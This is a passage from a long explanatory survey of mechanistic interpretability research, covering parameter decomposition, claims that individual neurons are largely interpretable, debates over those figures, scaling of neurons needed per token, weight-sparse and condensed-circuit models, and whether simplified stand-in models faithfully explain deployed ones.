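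VPD did better than learned dictionaries in two other ways. When the researchers raised the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. If this holds for other models, researchers could finally measure coverage of parts as a share of a stable total. VPD also split attention into pieces, while attribution graphs had mostly left attention unexplained. One pair of pieces made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction between the two pieces eliminated that attention in all of those heads.

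The post that announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Results from another group suggest this will be difficult. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed matrices from larger models, including Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion weights). Their method links each piece to a feature in the activations, similar to those an SAE finds. To test whether the pieces had coherent meanings, they showed a language model four passages in which one piece was active and a fifth in which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model picked correctly 62% of the time for their method and 20% for VPD, which is no better than guessing.

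Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves on a single matrix, so someone who knew the method better might have got better results. They left out the requirement that arbitrary combinations of ablations leave the output intact, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier to interpret in large models, but have passed a weaker test of whether they are the model's real mechanisms. Their main experiments covered one matrix in each of three models, so the 67-million-weight model is still the largest that either group has decomposed almost in full.

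## Are single neurons easier to explain than was thought?

A network's own neurons avoid two problems with learned dictionaries. The set of neurons is fixed, so everyone who studies a layer starts from the same list. Together the neurons also produce exactly what the MLP outputs, so there is no reconstruction error. Researchers turned to dictionaries anyway because they had mostly failed to describe individual neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

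### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. That year, Anthropic researchers also rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

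Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed his mind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he contrasts those results with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. He estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

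A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero. Most recent models use a different design, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums of the token's vector and multiplies them:

*activation = SiLU(first sum) × second sum*

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first sum acts as a gate. When it is well below zero, the activation is close to zero whatever the second sum is. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Positive and negative activations can serve different purposes, so Cammarata counts them separately.

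### A second look at the car and the cat

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Cammarata studied with Olah, contributed a lot to the belief that networks mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks they misinterpreted the model. The neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that the two have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

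In another famous circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata took this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons and later neurons reading it back out. That interpretation requires something later in the network to respond to the combination, but Cammarata now reports that nothing does. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

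This finding removes one of the best-known examples of superposition, but it covers only one circuit in one image classifier. Superposition could still occur in language models, which have to represent many more rare things.

Cammarata proposes an alternative, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron gains new functions close to the ones it already has, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each new function is related to the one before it.

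If he is right, the things a neuron is known to respond to are a clue to the others, which they wouldn't be if the network had packed concepts together arbitrarily. But knowing how a neuron came to respond to several things doesn't shorten the list. A researcher still has to know about both "diy" and "do it yourself" to predict when the finished neuron will be active. Researchers can also easily find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact, so the idea is most convincing for neurons they have watched during training.

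The retrained InceptionV1 is better evidence. Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, the late layers were still messy, so better tools can't be the whole reason for the difference.

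He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one had many neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks respond to a lack of space by combining unrelated concepts in single neurons, since the small versions should then have done so the most.

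An image classifier is a favourable case, though. Unlike a language model, it has a last layer that feeds into a fixed list of labelled categories, which makes the neurons in that layer more likely to match concepts that people already have names for.

### Why the figure rose

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tools, different networks and different definitions of success. Measuring exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap would require repeating the new audit on GPT-2 XL and applying the old score to Qwen3-32B, but other evidence gives a rough idea.

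Better tools make neurons easier to explain. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which are not neurons, and had suggested that circuits made of these units were much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's influence then closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

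The resulting circuits were small. When the researchers set every other neuron to its average activation, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating those 200 instead almost eliminated the preference. About 100 were enough to control which verb the model chose. The researchers also repeated the Dallas and Austin example with neurons instead of transcoder features, and found small groups that represented steps such as going from a city to its state. The model and its neurons had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the method. The method is better at finding the neurons that matter for a behaviour, but somebody still has to describe what they do.

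Tools can also make a neuron's behavior seem less coherent than it is. Cammarata's team studied a neuron that responded to the Titanic but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

The retrained InceptionV1 shows that the choice of network also affects how easy neurons are to explain. But it doesn't show how much of the difference between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B is due to that choice, since the two models differ in size, training data and neuron design.

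The standard changed at least as much. In 2023, a neuron counted towards the 1.7% if a description predicted its activations with a correlation above 0.7, which accounts for about half of their variance. In 2026, a neuron pole counted towards the 90% if it had one main job. A pole could pass even if nobody could predict its activations well, because the offshoots count as part of the job.

Counting poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) instead of whole neurons also raises the figure. If 90% of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main function in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two functions may be unrelated.

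Cammarata acknowledges most of this. He writes that the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what one views as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. In small samples that he examined more closely, he put the share at about 97%, considering only strong activations. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough indication.

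The 90% figure seems to be good evidence that most neurons in modern models are not random assortments, but it can't be compared directly with the 1.7% figure. It also needs a control, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in random directions about as often as in single units.

### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer's MLP consists of many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them.

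They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. On each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, but did not change one expert that is always in use. The loss rose by 2.9%.

A rise of 2.9% is modest but not negligible. For the invented model used earlier, with a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.6, it would leave a model about as good as one trained with 40% of the compute. The test also doesn't use descriptions. It shows that relatively few neurons do most of the computation for any one token, whether or not anyone understands them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also points out that the figures come from one model. In other models, the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size.

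Next, the researchers looked at how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons activated it on a given occasion and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar occasions into what they call modes. This is a better test than asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because two texts can look unrelated and still activate it for the same reason. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Tigges and colleagues also say that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

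Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a language model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This doesn't establish near-complete success, because random text is an easy comparison and even an overly broad description such as "the word stop" would probably do well.

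The same accuracy could also leave most positive predictions wrong in ordinary use, where any one neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the description gives the wrong answer for 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, it would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that don't, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right.

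The simulation test was harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had estimated from the description, token by token:

*share recovered = damage undone by the estimated activations / most damage that could have been undone*

The result was 73% for the range in which the neuron is strongly active. This is probably the most informative of the new figures, because the description must specify how active the neuron is on each token, and errors are weighted by how much they affect the model.

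The result still concerns one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model working normally, so it is closer to an average score for the descriptions than to a measure of how much of the computation they cover. To measure coverage, researchers would have to replace every neuron with its simulation at once.

The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore capture something about what drives the neurons, beyond summarising the examples they came from. But they could still miss a second, rarer kind of text that activates a neuron. For example, someone could write a passage that strongly activates the Colorado neuron without knowing that it also responds to tornadoes.

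### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most descriptions of a neuron cover when it is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the product of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to the output when it is active. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the output toward "John", a name that an automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention.

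To find out what a neuron adds, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a direction inside the network into words. It does this by estimating how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's later output, averaged over many texts. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.

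The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) report that noise from some text positions corrupts the average used to build the J-lens, and they describe an improved version. The count could also miss concepts that the lens can't express in words.

The result makes one kind of polysemanticity less worrying. If later layers receive only "John", they can use that output regardless of which John activated the neuron. But a person who wants to predict the model's behaviour also needs to know when the neuron will add "John", and the list of people, programs and books that activate it could be long.

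Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but are still interpretable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe individual neurons, but it also means that no single description explains why the model knows a given fact.

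*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests whether neurons are useful for practical tasks without a second network or any labels. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

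### The objections

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that others were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

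Potts's first point was fair when he made it. The essay was explicitly an informal working hypothesis, and its figures for language models came from preliminary audits. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap appeared weeks later, so the claim is now more than a hunch. The studies do less to answer his second point. If the main difficulty is working out how thousands of parts combine to produce an answer, being able to describe the parts helps but leaves most of the work undone.

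Nanda's team had already moved away from the goal of explaining whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it announced that it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judge progress by experiments. By that standard, a readable neuron is useful if it helps with such a problem. Shone and Dunlap's practical results, which bear on this, are mixed.

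Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He also hoped to encourage AI safety researchers, who are short of optimism. Cammarata and his critics disagree less than the headlines suggest. They agree that nobody has explained a large language model, and differ mainly over how much easier readable neurons would make explaining one.

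### How 90% and 0.01% can both be true

Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of the share of neuron poles in one open model that have one main function, not the share that someone has accurately described. Hilton's 0.01% is a share of the "inner workings" of the most capable models. Nobody has a standard way of counting those, so the figure is best taken as a judgement about how much remains to be explained.

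Two such measures can differ widely. Suppose a model has a million neurons, and researchers have accurately described 900,000 of them. They have also worked out how 20 million of the about 500 billion pairs of neurons interact. They have then explained 90% of the neurons but only 0.004% of the pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, so the second figure understates how much the researchers have explained, but the first doesn't account for interactions at all.

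ARC's strict standard helps explain why Hilton's figure is so low. Describing five of the 16 neurons in ARC's 432-weight network was not enough to meet it, so describing a neuron is only a first step. If weights were the unit, 0.01% of a trillion-weight model would be 100 million weights, far more than ARC has fully explained.

The two figures also refer to different models. Goodfire's published results are for open models, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders can't tell whether the same methods would work on the leading companies' models, whose architectures are secret, but thinks at least some of the work would carry over.

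The 90% figure is encouraging for someone who wants to know whether a model has a neuron for some topic, but Hilton's figure is more relevant for someone who wants a guarantee that the model will never do a particular thing.

### What a neuron's description leaves out

Attention is the most obvious omission, because neurons belong only to the MLPs. Even a perfect description of the "John" neuron would not explain how the information that a prompt was about the fourth Gospel reached the place where the neuron used it. Arora and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they calculate one neuron's influence on another, so their method has the same gap as attribution graphs.

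Descriptions also deal mainly with strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is about 6% of cases, and that stronger activations have more precise descriptions. Neurons tend to activate weakly on a broader range of inputs. According to Cammarata, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected to him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on voyages in general and on steam engines. Each weak activation contributes little, but removing the weakest 92.2% together caused the 2.9% rise in loss.

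Rare modes are also easy to omit. A description of the Colorado neuron that left out its tornado mode would be right almost every time, so the scores would hardly reveal the mistake.

Another problem is how neurons combine, which Cammarata himself calls an open question. After Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations, 320 neurons from the chosen experts were still active in each layer, or 12,800 per token in a model with 40 such layers. A researcher could accurately describe each one and still not know which ones determined the next word, or what the model would have done if a few of them had been slightly weaker.

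## Do larger models take more explaining, and can models be trained to take less?

Tigges and colleagues counted the neurons that matter for each token in only one model. In November 2026 the research group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. They measured the share of neurons each model needed on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, as in the earlier study.

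Seventeen of the models are dense, meaning that every token passes through all of their MLP neurons. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times as high:

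| Family | Weights, smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Implied rise for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 3.7-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |

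The last column puts the families on a common scale, on the assumption that the number of neurons needed grows as a power of the number of weights. The families still differ a lot, so size can't be the only factor.

### A falling share and a rising count

If the Gemma 3 trend continued, a model with 100 times as many weights as the largest Gemma 3 model would need only about 12% of its neurons on each token, and a researcher who wanted to explain one answer could ignore the rest. But that 12% would be about 6 million neurons. Interactions would grow even faster than the number of neurons, because 20 times as many neurons form 400 times as many pairs.

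The share matters more if the effort available for explaining a model grows in proportion to its size, because a falling share then makes each answer easier to explain. If a person has to follow how the answer arose, the count matters more, and it is already far too high. For describing the whole network, the total number of neurons matters, because different tokens use different neurons. In Gemma 3, that total rises from about 37,000 to 1.3 million.

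The 2.9% limit is also more lenient for larger models. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 1.6, and a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0. A 2.9% rise in loss increases the small model's distance from that minimum by about 6% and the large model's by about 15%. If both had to preserve the same share of what training had achieved, the large model would probably need even more neurons than the table suggests.

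These measurements come from one small group and cover only MLP neurons. They show how many neurons the models need, but the group has not yet published its test of whether those neurons have one main function.

The other six models are mixtures of experts, in which a router chooses the experts that process each token. In two of them, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead, so much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens first. An explanation of such a neuron would be incomplete without an explanation of the router.

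The group hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. But it did recalculate the share of active neurons needed in that model. Tigges and colleagues had kept about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the expert that is always in use is counted. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

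### Do the methods still work on large models?

Researchers have been testing circuit methods on large models since 2023, when Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Only the largest version could do this well, choosing the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights was right 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so explaining it could not have revealed how the larger model picks the right letter.

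Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLPs. The researchers calculated how much each one directly raised the right letter's score compared with the other three. Among the components that raised it, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total effect. Some of the heads read from the right letter and copied it to the output.

The tools for locating important components worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, but Lieberum and colleagues had more trouble working out how these heads identified the right letter. On ordinary questions, they could reduce the information a head uses to find that letter to three dimensions without harming its performance, and those dimensions seemed to encode something like "the Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this only partly explained the heads' behaviour. They also did not examine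 how the model determined which answer was true.

Applying a method to every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million dictionary entries in total. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, but only three of the 46 layers of the 27-billion version. The work took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes).

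According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion weights, and producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion weights. That is five times as much data as its predecessor required and nearly 40 times as many weights as in the largest model it was built to explain, although those weights are spread over many tools for several models.

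A large company can evidently afford this. The space needed to store one layer's activations also grows in proportion to the length of the token vector, while the layer's weights grow roughly with the square of that length. If the dictionary size and the amount of text stayed fixed, the cost of the tools would therefore rise more slowly than the size of the model. But larger models probably have more features and so need larger dictionaries.

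Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. The measurements Goodfire published in November concern a model with 35 billion. Methods that try to cover more of a network have mostly stayed with smaller ones. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

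*weight matrix ≈ sparse matrix A × sparse matrix B*

This method splits the matrix into pieces that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. It matched transcoders' accuracy with less than 1% of the data, and it worked on a matrix from Qwen3.5-27B. But the researchers replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 small. There they had to retrain the remaining nonzero values because errors from separate matrices can add up.

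### Training a model with few connections

Leo Gao, who had led the SAE work on GPT-4, and other OpenAI researchers tried to make the network itself simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero:

1. Training begins with every weight in use.
2. After each update, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the others to zero.
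3. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

Each neuron can then read from only a few entries of the token's vector, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they replaced parts of the model with their average activations and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

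In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. It does so in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
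3. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single mark.

The whole circuit has nine connections. When the researchers deleted circuits like this one and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

Another circuit was a more convincing demonstration because its explanation predicted mistakes. The model's task is to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far, which measures how deeply the list is nested. More tokens dilute the average, so a very long nested list should make the model use one bracket instead of two. Such lists did cause this error, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

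Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits in this way. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Even these explanations cover little of the network. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. OpenAI acknowledges in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

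### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to be as efficient as dense ones, but hope to build some that are about as capable as GPT-3. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra compute "terrible" and says the researchers accept the drawback of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

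When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. But they couldn't keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge a year later. Researchers have since trained larger sparse models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models of about 416 million weights trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. The sparsest kept a tenth of its weights, or about 42 million.

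Limiting how many neurons are active, rather than how many connections there are, may take fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of each layer's 8,192 neurons to be active at a time. Descriptions of its neurons scored 87% in a detection test, compared with 60% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss.

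The researchers trained 35 versions with different widths and limits, and the loss roughly followed a formula:

*loss ≈ 1.70 × width^(−0.038) × (active neurons per layer)^(−0.015)*

By this formula, making a model about 2.3 times as wide can compensate for cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight. That is a modest increase, but the formula comes from tiny models with a very simple vocabulary. The model also has ordinary attention heads, which need explaining too.

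### Checking the sparse models

A small circuit that performs a task well may still not reflect how the model works. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. The same kind of search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit had about 30 parts and was right more than 95% of the time, while a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 parts. The search can apparently assemble a mechanism from parts that the model uses for something else.

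Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for the search, the two people were always a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. That shortcut fails when both people are the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun for 81% of such sentences, so it must have been using a better method. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the original test were almost always wrong on them.

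Some parts also changed meaning. One was active on men's names in the original model but on women's names in the circuit. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and that the results are weak evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori also replaced the deleted parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues had used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

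Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. On new text, they put the weight back only where the rule applied:

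*recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − loss of full model) / (loss without the weight − loss of full model)*

For a rule to pass, restoring the weight where the rule applies must recover at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25%. The rule may apply to at most half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

In the OpenAI model, 15% of the sampled nonzero MLP weights had a rule that passed reliably. In Drori's sparse model the share was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the sampled weights in the OpenAI model, which was designed to be interpretable, still lack a reliable short description. Even when a rule passes, it describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

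Reported coverage depends heavily on the choice of denominator here. About 99% of the OpenAI model's weights are zero and need no explanation, so someone who counted them as explained could report coverage of more than 99% of its weights.

### Concentrating one behaviour

Retraining a model from scratch is not the only way to simplify it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with an ordinary trained model and gives it further training that concentrates one behaviour in fewer connections. Each round has four steps:

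1. Estimate how much each remaining connection between heads and MLPs matters for the behaviour.
2. Cut the least important 30%, by replacing what they carry with what they would have carried on a similar prompt with a different answer.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that the model's outputs match the original's despite the cuts. The original weights don't change.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy and general language ability remain within 5% of their original levels. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

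Senthil Kumar tried this on four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion weights. The circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without the adapter, the same procedure produced circuits 7.4 times as large, so most of the gain comes from changing the model.

A computer can test every subset of the connections in a small circuit. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, but one with 400 has about 10^120, which is far too many to test. Senthil Kumar tested every subset for the 19 smallest circuits and found that 11 of them needed all their connections.

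It is harder to settle how well a condensed circuit describes the original model. In the median run, the adapted model's circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of new examples. Typically, a standard search of the original model had also picked out all of that circuit's connections. The condensed circuit predicted the original model's errors better than a standard circuit of the same size. Given one example the original got right and one it got wrong, the condensed circuit ranked them correctly about 89% of the time, compared with about 65% for the standard circuit.

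The process can lose parts of a known circuit. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. It kept all the ordinary name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers. A standard search found 25 of the 26 heads, along with 36 others that have no known role.

Senthil Kumar also changed the information that, according to Wang and colleagues, determines which name the name movers avoid. This should switch the output to the other name. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The published explanation fits the condensed circuit better than the model it was meant to explain, which suggests that the original model has other ways of producing the answer.

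The method simplifies only the behaviour it targets. The circuit for the names task became about 16 times smaller, while circuits for the other three behaviours stayed the same size. Covering a whole model this way would require listing its behaviours and making a separate adapted version for each. The reported sizes exclude what happens inside each remaining head and MLP, and the adapter's own weights.

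### Does explaining a stand-in count?

If researchers fully explained a simplified model that gives the same answer as the deployed model on 96.5% of prompts, their explanation would predict the wrong answer for the deployed model on the other 3.5%. On the prompts where the two models agree, the explanation would predict the right answer, but the deployed model might reach it in a different way.

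*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical network whose true mechanism the researchers knew. The kind of transcoder used in attribution graphs can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. Its outputs still match the network's, but the explanation leaves out the intermediate steps.

Better evidence would come from changing an intermediate step in the stand-in and checking that the same change has the same effect in the deployed model. Gao and colleagues have started on this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. At each layer, "bridges" translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalizes changes to the dense model's predictions when a calculation begins in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

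The researchers tested the bridges on small four-layer models. They changed one value in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both values by hand, so the results show that the two models share some intermediate steps, but not how many.

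Explaining a stand-in can therefore count towards coverage of the deployed model, but only for the steps and inputs where researchers have checked that the two correspond. Backup mechanisms and responses to rare prompts are most likely to be missing from a stand-in, because they contribute little to the averages it is trained to match. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of prompts about something important, such as deception. That would take much less compute than covering everything, but the result would depend on choosing the right prompts.

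None of this would be necessary if companies deployed the simplified model itself. Some changes that make a network easier to explain may have no drawbacks, as with the ordinary architectural improvements that made InceptionV1's last layer readable. But a weight-sparse model would need at least 100 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run.

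## Does each explanation make the next one easier?

Companies replace their models often, so the effort needed to explain each new model depends on how much earlier work carries over. Each new explanation should be easier than the last if different models learn the same mechanisms, if one model uses the same parts for many tasks, and if descriptions written for one model still hold in the next. But researchers who explain the most common mechanisms first may then face a very large number of rare ones, each of which adds little coverage. Both effects could occur at once.

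### Do different models learn the same things?

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if the same features form in every network, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on each new model. Otherwise, researchers would have to pick a few important models to study and hope that these stop changing every year. Their evidence was mostly about simple features, such as curve detectors, which they found in four image classifiers with different designs.

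In language models, the best example is probably the induction head, which continues a sequence the model has already seen. Induction heads form early in training in models of every size with more than one layer, so an explanation of them is useful for almost any language model.

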